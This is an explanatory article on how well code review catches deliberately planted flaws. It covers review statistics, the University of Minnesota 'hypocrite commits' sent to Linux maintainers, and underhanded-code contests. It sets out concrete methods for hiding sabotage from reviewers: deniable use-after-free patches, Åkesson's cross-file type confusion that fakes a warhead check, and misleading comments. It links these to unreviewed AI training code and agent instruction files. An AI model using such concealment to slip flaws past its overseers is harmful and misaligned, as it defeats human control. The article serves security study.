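# How well code review catches deliberately planted flaws

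## What code review does, and why a planted flaw differs from a mistake

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before the project accepts it. Large software companies commonly use it, as do most big open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. Programmers use it to catch mistakes, keep code readable and spread knowledge of a program among its maintainers. It is also a check on the author, because no one can change the program without someone else seeing the change.

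It is much less certain how well code review works against an author who means harm. Such an author puts a defect into the code on purpose (a planted flaw) and needs the reviewer to let it through. This is an old question in computer security. It now also concerns companies that build AI models, because a few lines in the code that trains or runs a model can change what the model does for all its users.

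### One change, from its author to the merge

*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes the steps of code review at Google, whose in-house review tool has the same name. Suppose a programmer wants to change how a server checks the length of incoming messages. She edits her own copy of the code and uploads a snapshot, and automatic analysers flag style errors and some common bugs. She then picks a reviewer, or lets a tool pick one from the team, and the request sets off automated tests. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the old and new versions side by side with the altered lines marked. If he wants to see code she didn't change, including code elsewhere that relies on the length check, he has to look it up.

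The reviewer comments on particular lines. The author edits the code or replies, then uploads a new snapshot, and the two may repeat these steps. When the reviewer is satisfied, he marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Google also requires approval from someone with authority over that part of the code, who is often the same reviewer. The author can then commit the change to the shared code, which many projects call merging.

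Parts of this process depend on trust. A reviewer may give an LGTM while comments are still open and never check how the author handled them, and the tool does not require a second LGTM after late edits. In an emergency, the author can force the change in and have a colleague review it afterwards. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe this trust as a deliberate choice that saves a lot of time when author and reviewer are in different time zones.

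A code audit is a longer examination of a whole program rather than a single change, usually by specialists. Auditors know they are looking for defects, and no colleague is waiting for them to finish. They can also see the combined effect of a series of changes. A reviewer who sees one change at a time can miss a flaw that an attacker has spread over three small changes, because each is harmless alone.

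Automated tests run the program and compare what it does with what somebody expected. A test of the length check might send one ordinary message and one enormous one, and miss a flaw that appears at only one length in between. Reading the code can find what such tests miss. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts the first published measurement, from 1976, in which Fagan reported that inspection of an IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, against 8 from unit tests (tests of small parts in isolation). Fagan's inspections were formal: participants prepared beforehand, and the author and reviewers met in person. Few organisations work that way now, so his figures are a poor guide to what a reviewer will find in half an hour with a diff.

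### What reviewers find in ordinary work

The lighter modern form of review is quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections. The employee who introduced review at Google told the researchers that its main purpose was to make people write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a change each had recently put through review, two said the comments had found a bug.

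*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. The study also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of these, 29% were about improving readability and coding practice, and 14% were about defects. Most of the defect comments dealt with simple logic errors, such as overlooking an unusual input. Five of the 570 comments were about security.

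Other studies mostly found a similar pattern. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, summarize earlier research in which roughly 75% of review comments concerned maintainability (how easy the code is to read and alter later). *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) is an exception, reporting that 44.4% of expert reviewers' comments concerned correctness and reliability and 19.1% concerned security. Those figures cover only experts' comments that asked for something to be done, so they probably show review near its best. The Microsoft sample included every comment, even questions about what the code was for.

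Many changes get no comments. Yang and colleagues cite studies of pull requests (proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub) in which 64.7% had no comments and 18% had little more than an LGTM ("looks good to me"). Reviewers may also be reading less closely as AI tools write more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand changed lines from early 2024 to June 2026. The rate fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with traceable AI help and to 46% for the rest. Cleaner code would also draw fewer comments, so the drop is at most suggestive, but the older Google and Microsoft figures may make current review look more thorough than it is.

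Reviewers seem slow to think of security in particular. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on when reviewing, and nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. People may well overstate their diligence when asked about it directly, and the gap is a warning about any test of review, because a reviewer who has been told to look for flaws is doing a different job from one who has not.

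### How to count what review catches

None of these figures measures how often review catches a flaw. Two of the 44 engineers reported that a bug was found, but nobody knows how many of the 44 changes contained one, so review may have caught every bug or only a small share. Planting flaws solves this problem because whoever planted them knows how many there were.

Suppose experimenters submit ten changes, each with one planted flaw. Reviewers recognise four of the flaws and reject those changes. They reject two more because one duplicates existing work and the other ignores the project's style rules. They accept the remaining four, including the flaws. The detection rate, the share of planted flaws that reviewers recognise as flaws, is 40%. The number of stopped changes, those the project did not accept, whatever the reason, is six.

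Review stopped 60% of these attacks, but that figure is misleading because it includes changes rejected for style. An attacker can tidy such a change and resubmit it, and the reviewer still won't know that it contains a planted flaw.

A change can also be merged after a reviewer recognises its flaw. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) studied reviews in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and in the programming language PHP. In 6–9% of cases where a reviewer raised a weakness that could lead to a security problem, the project merged the change with the discussion unresolved. If that happened to one of the four recognised flaws in the example, the detection rate would still be 40%, but only five changes would have been stopped.

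A false alarm is a warning about sound code. If the reviewers in the example also objected to three sound pieces of code, then four of their seven warnings were right. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every line will catch every planted flaw, but colleagues will soon stop listening.

### What changes when the flaw is deliberate

Honest mistakes occur wherever programmers happen to be working, but an attacker can choose a place that reviewers check less carefully. In OpenSSL and PHP, Charoenwet and colleagues found that errors in handling memory and other resources made up 17–29% of the known vulnerabilities but only 4–9% of the weaknesses that reviewers discussed. Reviewers are also weaker on unfamiliar code, which 91% of the Microsoft programmers said took them longer to review. Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 pull requests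 that changed instruction files, which tell AI coding agents in plain language how to behave in a project. Over 70% of the pull requests received no substantive review of those instructions, and most of the edits were bundled with other work. An average detection rate over randomly placed flaws will therefore tend to overstate the protection against someone who chooses where to put them.

The attacker also controls the explanation of the change. Reviewers at Microsoft told Bird and Bacchelli that their hardest task was understanding why the author had made a change. They read the author's description and, when that is not enough, ask the author. This works well when the author is honest, but when the author has planted a flaw, the reviewer is relying on the attacker to explain the code.

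Planted flaws also vary in deniability, the degree to which a flaw, once discovered, can pass for an honest mistake. In the length check, if the code should accept messages shorter than 256 bytes and the author writes "shorter than or equal to", the server may write one byte past the space set aside for the message, which an attacker can exploit in some programs. Programmers make this mistake all the time. By contrast, a line that grants administrator rights to anyone who sends a certain secret word has no innocent explanation. Deniability also has drawbacks for an attacker. The flaws that look most like everyday errors include the simple logic errors that reviewers are best at spotting, and a disguised flaw may be harder to exploit than an open back door, or someone else may find it first.

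Deniability lets an attacker fail without being exposed. A reviewer who spots the wrong comparison asks for a correction without recognising an attack, and the author keeps a good reputation for the next attempt. If review stops each attempt with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − *s*ⁿ. At the 60% in the example, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 78%. Even at 90%, the chance over ten attempts is about 65%. In practice the attempts may not be independent. A run of odd mistakes should make reviewers warier, which lowers the attacker's chances, but the attacker also learns from each rejection what reviewers look for, which raises them.

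An author can learn a reviewer's habits more easily when the same reviewer keeps reading her code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 46.9% of the pull requests in its statistical models, a single reviewer, human or AI, handled at least half of the author's pull requests. Over months, such an author finds out whether the reviewer opens the surrounding code, runs the change or mostly comments on naming. If the reviewer is a commercially available AI product, she may not need months, because she can test the flaw on her own copy before submitting it.

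### Three kinds of attacker

How much of this an attacker can use depends on access and trust. An unknown outsider has very little of either. He can send changes to an open-source project but cannot approve them, and he cannot send any to a company with closed code. The University of Minnesota researchers who submitted flawed patches to the Linux kernel were in this position. Maintainers have no history with such a person and may reject his change because it is unwanted or clumsy, without noticing the flaw, so they can reject far more flawed changes than they recognise as flawed. But he has no reputation to lose and can easily return under a new name.

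A trusted contributor has earned standing in the project through useful work, sometimes over years. Reviewers expect the contributor's changes to be good, and the contributor may have the right to approve other people's. Sadowski and colleagues note that some open-source projects let trusted committers commit changes before they are reviewed. An attacker in this position takes a serious risk by planting a flaw that couldn't be passed off as a mistake, because exposure would destroy the standing they had earned.

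The employee is an insider too, with legitimate access, but she works on code that outsiders cannot see. She knows her colleagues and often chooses which of them will review her changes. She can routinely make the late edits and emergency commits that Google allows. But her employer knows who she is, and company records tie her name to every change, so deniability matters more to her than to anyone else. She may also be able to avoid review altogether, in which case its detection rate doesn't affect the outcome. Chromium's *code review owners* page, part of the documentation for the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, describes one such route. A bot lets certain routine changes skip code review, including clean reverts, which undo an earlier change exactly. The project does not let the bot give the separate approval required from a code owner. If it could, anyone able to create a revert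 could quietly remove a security fix with no other person involved.

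## The University of Minnesota's flawed patches to the Linux kernel

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested code review in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. They sent its maintainers small patches (proposed changes) containing planted flaws, without telling them it was a study. In April 2021 a senior maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, and dozens of developers had to review its earlier contributions again.

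The emails between the researchers and the maintainers don't fully support either side's account of the experiment. Wu and Lu presented it as proof that an outsider can get vulnerabilities past the kernel's reviewers. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, concluded that review had worked.

### The experiment

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu assume an attacker with no standing in the project. The attacker can read the source code and run analysis tools on it, but can only submit small patches that fix minor faults. Each patch has to get past maintainers who are honest and short of time. The patches therefore went through ordinary review, unlike the back door that an intruder tried to insert into a copy of the kernel's code in 2003.

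Wu and Lu called their patches "hypocrite commits". Such a patch seems to fix a minor bug but also adds the last condition needed for a much worse one. The other conditions are already in the kernel and are harmless by themselves. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will see a sensible fix. Recognizing the danger requires knowing how code elsewhere uses the same memory.

The more serious fault in this experiment was a use-after-free. A program written in C, the kernel's main language, requests memory and frees it, or gives it back, when it has finished. If another part of the program keeps using that memory, it may read or overwrite whatever the system has put there since. Often the program crashes, but sometimes an attacker can control what the memory now holds and take over the machine. Honest programmers regularly make this mistake, for instance when two parts of a program each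 free the same memory, so someone who plants a use-after-free can plausibly claim it was an accident.

The paper describes three patches, each under five lines. One added a missing error message, and another was presented as a fix for a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The third corrected a reference count, which tracks how many parts of the kernel are using an object so that the kernel can free it when the count reaches zero. One researcher prepared all three within a week, and the patches were sent under the invented names "George Acosta" and "James Bond". Wu and Lu did not establish that anyone could exploit the flaws, and wrote that doing so might be impossible. They were testing whether maintainers would notice a bug, not a working back door.

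The researchers also wrote that, as a safeguard, they would tell a maintainer about the flaw as soon as he approved a patch, ask him not to apply it and give him a correct one. They said the maintainers in all three cases confirmed that they would not apply the flawed patches. A reader would assume from this that maintainers had approved all three.

### What the maintainers did with each patch

The board's report of 5 May 2021 lists five submissions made under false names. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) reproduces the list with the time of each submission. A week before the board's report, the researchers published their correspondence with the maintainers in *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). The table is based on those emails and the researchers' notes on them.

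| Sent in 2020 | Purpose of the patch | Planted flaw | Maintainers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Clean up after an error in firmware code | None: the researchers call it a valid fix that they sent from a false address by accident | No reply among the published emails | Never merged |
| 9 August | Fix a memory leak in console code | Use-after-free | Recognised a near copy of a patch that had caused a use-after-free in 2019 | Rejected |
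| 20 August | Add an error message to an encryption driver | Intended, but the code was sound | Approved it | Merged, then removed in 2021 |
| 20 August | Correct a reference count in the RapidIO driver | Use-after-free | Found other faults and missed the planted one | Sent back, never resubmitted |
| 21 August | Correct a reference count in a flash-memory driver | Releases the same object twice | Suggested a tidier layout and missed the planted flaw | Sender withdrew it |

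Maintainers rejected the console patch faster than any other planted flaw they dismissed on its merits. Jiri Slaby turned it down about seven hours after it was sent, because it reminded him of almost the same fix, sent by somebody else in 2019. The maintainers had accepted that fix and then removed it because it caused a use-after-free. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, added that he had a whole talk about that change. It seems fair to count this flaw as recognised, since the maintainers knew that the change was wrong and why. But they knew this because they had let the same flaw in a year earlier, and Wu and Lu had picked it without knowing that history.

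Dan Carpenter replied to the RapidIO patch in less than five hours. He pointed out a use-after-free that was already in the function, called its error handling "kind of rubbish" and explained how to reorganise it. He didn't mention the use-after-free that the patch would add. His reorganisation would have released the object after the error message that used it, so it would probably have removed the most immediate form of the planted flaw without anyone recognising it.

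Miquel Raynal, reviewing the flash-memory patch, suggested putting the new lines in one place and separating the code for success from the code for failure. He didn't notice that an existing clean-up routine already released the object. The next day "James" wrote that he had rechecked the function, found the existing release and now thought his patch was meaningless. Raynal thanked him anyway. Contributors routinely answer comments like Raynal's with a second version, which could have kept the planted flaw. *A Full Disclosure* is therefore too confident in arguing that the patch clearly could not have got in because Raynal had raised other issues.

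Herbert Xu approved the encryption patch on 28 August. Later that day "George" asked him whether two of its lines should be swapped, and Xu replied, correctly, that he didn't think it mattered. The researchers had thought they were planting a use-after-free, but they later concluded that the patch was sound and let the merge stand. Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *Revert "crypto"*, reverted it the following April because the project cannot knowingly accept anonymous contributions. He added that the patch's author had not understood how that part of the kernel works.

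The maintainers recognised the planted flaw in only one of the three patches that actually had one, but none of the three entered the kernel. Nobody in the published exchanges suspected an attack. Kroah-Hartman remarked "Nice name..." on seeing the signature "James Bond", but then asked the contributor to mark the original leak report as invalid, as he might have asked any newcomer.

In *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, Sharma quotes the board's conclusion that developers "caught, or ignored" every invalid submission and that review "worked as intended". The first claim is correct about what entered the kernel, but the second is generous because it credits review for two flaws the reviewers had missed.

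The paper's account has worse problems. The maintainers approved only one of its three patches, and that one had no flaw. No published email shows Wu and Lu telling a maintainer that he had just approved a planted flaw and asking him to stop. The closest is the withdrawal by "James" of a patch that the paper leaves out. Wu and Lu also wrote that their patches never got beyond email, but the encryption patch had become part of the kernel. *A Full Disclosure* concedes that the paper should have made clear that this patch was not buggy.

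The board and the university also counted the submissions differently. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches in the experiment, one of them valid. The board also lists a fifth, the firmware fix of 4 August, which the researchers do not regard as part of the study.

Three flawed patches are too few to give a detection rate. At the 95% confidence level, one recognition in three is consistent with any true rate between about 1% and 91%. All three patches were stopped, but that is weak evidence too, since a process that stops only half of such patches would still stop three in a row one time in eight. The researchers also chose flaws that they expected to be hard to see, but happened to repeat a mistake that the maintainers remembered well, which a more careful attacker could have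 avoided by checking the history.

The RapidIO exchange is only one case, but inattention is unlikely to explain it. An experienced reviewer with no warning read a one-line change carefully enough to find a real memory error nearby, yet missed the one in the change itself. It is unclear whether the flaw would have reached users, because no planted flaw got as far as the automatic bug-finding tools that maintainers run on merged code, and some maintainers now also use AI reviewers.

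Wu and Lu thought they had planted four flaws, but the encryption patch did not contain one, so they had planted only three. If they had counted Xu's approval of that patch as a failure of review, they would have been wrong. Others who run such tests could make the same mistake.

### How much the project relies on trust

On 27 August, while two of the patches were still under discussion or waiting for approval, Wu wrote to the maintainers under his own name. He asked what they thought about contributors who introduce security bugs on purpose, without disclosing that he had just submitted some himself. *A Full Disclosure* reprints Kroah-Hartman's reply, which is a useful account of the kernel project's approach to review.

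Kroah-Hartman objected to treating any contributor as a special risk. He wrote that maintainers have to check everyone's patches because everyone makes mistakes, and that he trusts people to be around to fix theirs. He also wrote that maintainers don't re-review a batch of changes they take in from a trusted colleague, because they trust that the colleague has already reviewed it.

This makes sense for a project that, by Kroah-Hartman's count, has about 4,000 developers a year, 1,000 of them new. It also means that whether a stranger's patch is accepted may depend on one maintainer's review. In the published exchanges on the RapidIO, encryption and flash-memory patches, a single maintainer replied to each, and no one else responded to the copies sent to public mailing lists. The kind of trust Kroah-Hartman described doesn't apply to a contributor who plants a bug and hopes nobody will ever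 fix it.

### Catch rates from earlier kernel bugs

The paper's other evidence involved no deception, and it covers many more bugs. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020. One group consisted of bugs that maintainers had identified in review and blocked. The other consisted of bugs that had got into the kernel and that somebody had found later. They defined the catch rate as

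catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + merged)

and worked it out separately for several features that make a bug harder to see.

| What the bug involved | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Concurrency (parts of the program running at the same time) | 19.4% |
| Implicit release (a routine frees memory although its name gives no hint of it) | 36.3% |
| Aliases (two names for the same memory) | 38.4% |
| Error paths (code that runs only after something has failed) | 42.0% |
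| Indirect calls (the program settles which routine to call only as it runs) | 5 of 9 bugs |
| Baseline | 56.6% |

The maintainers catch 19.4% of concurrency bugs, or about one in five. That rate is plausible because when two pieces of code run at the same time, a reviewer has to imagine every order in which their steps could happen, and the diff usually shows only one of the pieces. The figure for indirect calls is close to the baseline, but it comes from only nine bugs, too few for a firm conclusion.

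As far as anyone knows, all of these bugs were accidents, written by people who wanted their code to work. Many of those people were well known to the reviewers. Wu and Lu found that kernel maintainers had written 37.3% of small patches that introduced publicly registered vulnerabilities. Reviewers might read an unknown outsider's patches more carefully than a fellow maintainer's, in which case the catch rates for these bugs would be too low for the outsider's patches. But an outsider who plants a flaw can also choose where to put it, which would make the rates too high. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

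Wu and Lu call the catch rates upper bounds because they could count a merged bug only if somebody had found it by 2020, and some bugs stay hidden for a long time. In one of their examples, a single added line that looked like an ordinary fix left a use-after-free in the kernel for five years. Counting undiscovered bugs would increase the denominator and lower every rate.

This argument works only if the count of caught bugs is complete, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. A merged bug that someone later fixes leaves a permanent trace in the kernel's history, while a caught bug leaves at most an email. The reviewer may ask for a different layout without naming the bug, as Carpenter did, or a colleague may spot the bug before the author posts the patch publicly. Suppose the records contain 50 caught bugs and 50 merged ones, a catch rate of 50%. If another 50 merged bugs are still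 undiscovered, the true rate is 33%. If reviewers stopped another 50 that the researchers never found, it is 67%. Wu and Lu do not explain how they searched for caught bugs, and they give percentages without counts except for indirect calls, so a reader can't tell which error is bigger.

The researchers chose the features by studying 138 vulnerabilities that had slipped past review, which may also have lowered the catch rates. Some of those vulnerabilities probably appear again in the catch-rate data. If they do, the rates are low partly because the researchers picked features that are common among missed bugs.

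A second comparison measured how long each kind of bug stayed in the kernel before someone fixed it. Concurrency bugs lasted longest, followed by bugs in error paths, implicit releases and aliases. Concurrency is therefore the hardest feature on both measures. But error paths rank second by survival time, even though reviewers caught them more often than the other three. I'd put some weight on the result for concurrency, and very little on the order of the rest.

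If maintainers caught planted flaws at the baseline rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one flaw past review.

### The ban and the re-review

The experiment led to the ban eight months later, though the immediate trigger was a misunderstanding. On 6 April 2021, another project at the university sent five new patches. According to It's FOSS, one maintainer, Al Viro, found a patch from the group useless, and Kroah-Hartman connected it with the earlier paper. Kroah-Hartman told the sender to stop submitting "known-invalid patches" and accused the sender's professor of playing games with the review process. He banned the university, and on 21 April he called for the removal of all the group's contributions until somebody had rechecked them.

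The new patches came from an experimental bug-finding tool, according to an article from the Linux news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. They were not part of any experiment on reviewers. The university later said they were superfluous and of poor quality, but sent in good faith. On 22 April, Cook (2021) wrote for the advisory board in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* that the vast majority of the university's patches also seemed to have been sent in good faith.

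In 2020, maintainers mistook planted flaws for ordinary clumsy work. By 2021 they had good reason to be suspicious, and they wrongly concluded that some clumsy patches were deliberately flawed. These mistakes show that even people who have read thousands of patches can tell little about an author's intentions from a small bad one.

The re-review covered 435 commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the result:

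- 349 were correct
- 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing
- 25 had faults that later commits had already fixed
- 12 no longer mattered
- 9 dated from before the research group existed
- 1 came out at its author's request

The board's report thanked 85 developers for this work, as David Wheeler noted in the comments on LWN's article *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The project then removed 37 of the university's patches, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

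Apart from the experiment, the second review found that at least 64 of the 435 commits, or about 15%, were wrong when maintainers accepted them, although their authors meant well. "Wrong" includes fixes that didn't fix anything, so 64 is not a count of vulnerabilities. Nor is 15% a measure of how often review misses flaws, because nobody knows how many faulty patches from the same group the maintainers had rejected. The second reviewers had a large advantage over the first, since they knew they were looking for flaws and had reason to distrust the authors, but they may still have missed some.

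A search by author also misses patches sent from addresses that nobody has linked to the author. After the report came out, the university told the board that it had missed four patches a visiting student had sent from a private address. None had been merged, and Cook thanked the university for the disclosure, which a real attacker would have had no reason to make.

### Testing reviewers without their consent

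Wu and Lu expected objections and argued in the paper that they were studying a process rather than the behaviour of individuals. They collected no personal data, hid details that would identify the maintainers, and kept the patches short to waste little of anyone's time. The university's institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people, had decided that the experiment was not human research and given them a formal exemption.

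Many in the Linux community thought this was plainly wrong. Wheeler (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, objected that the researchers had experimented on people without asking them and had consulted the review board only afterwards. In the discussion of *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, one of the four researchers who had complained to the organisers of the conference due to publish the paper argued that wasted time is a harm, that the deception made things worse, and that a research group can't judge its own ethics.

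One reader in that discussion thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with a medical experiment. He pointed out that shops vary their prices to see what customers will do, and that his own employer sends staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Another reader answered that somebody senior has approved the phishing test, and that employees accept such monitoring when they take the job. No one in charge of the kernel had approved the experiment, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, had not agreed to be tested.

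The reply seems right to me, and it suggests a better way to run the test. A project's leaders could agree to it in advance and have the power to stop it, while individual reviewers would know only that tests happen from time to time. Reviewers might then read a little more carefully than usual, which would make the measurement less accurate, though a project that wants careful reviewers may not mind.

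The university conceded problems with the study's conduct much sooner than with its classification. On 21 April the department said that its leaders had learned the details of the study that day. Meissner (2021) forwarded the statement to a security mailing list in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*. The researchers apologised three days later. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* quotes them as calling the affair "a breach of the shared trust in the open source community". By 27 April they had withdrawn the paper. They had also asked the maintainers who answered the patches for consent to publish the emails, and received it that morning.

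In its statement of 9 May, the University of Minnesota called the experiment "inappropriately designed" and "ill-conceived", but it did not say the review board had been wrong. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, wrote in the LWN discussion that the university was still denying that the experiment was research on human subjects. He suspected it had little choice, because the work had a federal grant and admitting that it was might mean paying the money back.

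The advisory board found that the researchers had broken several of the project's written rules, including the one against false identities, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. The board asked the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before sending them and promised to write a guide for researchers who want to work with the kernel.

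## Contests in writing innocent-looking malicious code

Since 2004, programmers have competed to write underhanded code, which looks innocent to a reader but does something harmful. Contestants have had more time than the Minnesota researchers, who prepared their three patches within a week. The entries are better evidence of what a skilled attacker can hide than of how often a reviewer would find it.

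### Miscounted votes and lost luggage

Daniel Horn started the first of these contests around the 2004 US presidential election. *The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004) asked for a short program, in C or a related language, that read a string of letters (K for Kerry, B for Bush, N for Nader) and printed each candidate's total. The totals had to favour one candidate. In one category the program could miscount at any time, while in the other it had to count correctly until election day, 2 November. Judges read the programs and ran the one that looked most correct, which won if it miscounted. Entrants earned a bonus if their false totals still added up to the right number of votes.

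A program that cheats on only one day can pass every test before then. Paul Parkanzky won the category for such programs with one that spelled out the date in a message but reserved too little memory for it. "Second" is one letter longer than "first" or "third", so on 2 November the message overflowed into neighbouring memory and Bush gained votes.

Scott Craver, an information security professor at Binghamton University, entered Horn's contest and the next year founded the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. In its *FAQ* he writes that he was impressed that such a short program could fail on one specific day. He set a new task each year. The 2007 task was to write an encryption program that fails between 0.1% and 1% of the time (Craver, 2008, *2008 Underhanded C Contest Officially Open*). In 2008 entrants had to write a program that blacked out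 parts of an image but left the hidden pixels recoverable, and the contest received more than 100 programs.

The Underhanded C Contest's scoring rewarded much of what a real attacker needs. *The 2009 challenge* (2009) gave more points for short, readable code and for flaws that stayed inconspicuous under syntax highlighting. It also rewarded bad behaviour that was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake".

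The 2009 task was to write an airline luggage routing program that let a check-in clerk send a bag astray by typing only a free-text comment. Sam Blackburn won with a 99-line program that replaced swear words in the comments with censored versions from a list. He had left one comma out of the list. C joins two pieces of quoted text when nothing separates them, so the program replaced "damn" with nine characters instead of four. The longer comment could overrun its space and change the marker that makes the program ignore a record, and the clerk could claim to have known nothing about it.

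One runner-up hid the flaw in a single clumsy line of an otherwise very readable program. The line contained a mix-up between the digit 0 and the invisible character that ends a piece of text in C, along with unnecessary comparisons. The organisers thought the clumsiness made the flaw look like a beginner's mistake. The disguise would suit an unknown contributor better than a senior employee, whose colleagues know she normally writes better code.

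### A fake warhead that passes inspection

The 2015 contest drew over 40 entries for a problem in arms control. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors must check that each warhead contains real fissile material. A detector records the warhead's gamma rays as a spectrum, a row of counts at different energies, in which materials such as plutonium produce peaks. Because the spectrum would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, a program compares it with a trusted reference and shows the inspector only a "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the country under inspection could get a "yes" for a fake (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

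Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, invites readers to look for the flaw before they open his explanation. The program appears to do the following:

1. It adds up the counts in the test spectrum and answers no if the total is too small compared with the reference.
2. It smooths both spectra, replaces each value with the change from that value to the next, and smooths again, so that the peaks stand out from the noise.
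3. It treats the two results as lists of numbers, A and B, and computes cos θ = (A · B) ÷ (|A| |B|), which equals 1 when they have exactly the same shape.
4. It answers yes if the cosine reaches a chosen threshold.

In the accompanying note, Åkesson cites a published method for the third step, reports a trial on 1,000 pairs of spectra from the same material and 1,000 pairs from different materials, and recommends a threshold of 0.6.

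The flaw is that two files define the same type of number with different sizes. C usually stores a fractional number in 8 bytes (a `double`) or 4 (a `float`). Åkesson's program declares its numbers as `float_t`, which his header, a file of shared definitions, defines as an 8-byte number. The main file includes this header, but the file that computes the cosine instead includes C's standard mathematics header, where `float_t` is typically 4 bytes. The compiler translates each file separately and detects no error in either. When the program runs, the main file passes rows of 8-byte numbers to a function that reads them as 4-byte numbers.

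Suppose the spectrum has 1,000 values, which take up 8,000 bytes. The cosine function reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it stops after 4,000 bytes and never reads the second half of the spectrum.

The function also misreads the left half, because it treats each 8-byte value as two 4-byte values. The counts are whole numbers, presumably below a million, so the second 4 bytes of each value are all zeros and add nothing to the cosine. The first 4 bytes contain the sign, the exponent (which sets the number's rough size) and the leading digits. An 8-byte number uses 11 bits for its exponent and a 4-byte number uses 8, so the function reads the last three exponent bits as digits. This divides the exponent by eight, which is roughly the same as taking the eighth root of the number. The function reads 10 as about 2.6 and 1,000 as about 4.5, so a peak 100 times as high as another comes out less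 than twice as high.

The cosine therefore depends on where the peaks in the left half of the spectrum are, and hardly at all on their height. Åkesson explains how a country could exploit this. It leaves a little of the real material in the fake, which puts small peaks in the correct places, and adds another radioactive substance with peaks in the right half. The extra radiation satisfies the check on the total, which the main file computes correctly, but is left out of the cosine. One of his forged spectra passes at any threshold up to 0.72. Many of the cruder forgeries he generated at random failed, but the country could choose one that worked.

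Åkesson's preprocessing also helps the attack. It averages over 16 values because dividing by a power of two keeps the second half of each number full of zeros. Craver judged that a reader who misses the type confusion will find nothing else suspicious in the code. To catch it, a reviewer would have to notice that one file lacks an `#include` line, which a diff would not show, and know that a standard header defines the same name. If someone did notice, Åkesson could say that he forgot the header, as programmers often do.

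About a third of the entrants instead made a calculation such as 0 ÷ 0 produce "not a number", a special value that makes any greater-than or less-than comparison false. They then wrote the final test so that a false comparison counted as a match. Craver left most of these entries off his short list, in some cases because an unchecked division makes C programmers suspicious.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit that sponsored the contest, said at the time that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control verification code. Its *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* warns that a program like Åkesson's could let a state take credit for disarmament without disarming.

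### Contests in other languages

Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its developers have used underhanded-code contests to find weaknesses in the language, an aim listed in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* (Mehta, 2024). *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) reports that many entrants in the first contest, in 2017, gave their own variables the names of built-in values, such as the current time, so that a familiar word no longer had its usual meaning. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest, and the entries showed that the warnings were incomplete. A later contest, on methods for upgrading contracts, produced 16 qualifying entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020).

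Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, exploited technical weaknesses in cryptography, so better warnings would do little against them. Wheeler concludes that specialists must review such code in depth. A reviewer who knows the programming language well but not the mathematics could miss the flaw even after understanding every line.

A 2015 JavaScript contest suggested how comments can mislead reviewers. Its organiser noticed that he tended to skip code with a good comment above it. More than one entrant exploited this habit with a link to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reviewers are used to seeing such links beside unusual code.

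### Wheeler's test of simple countermeasures

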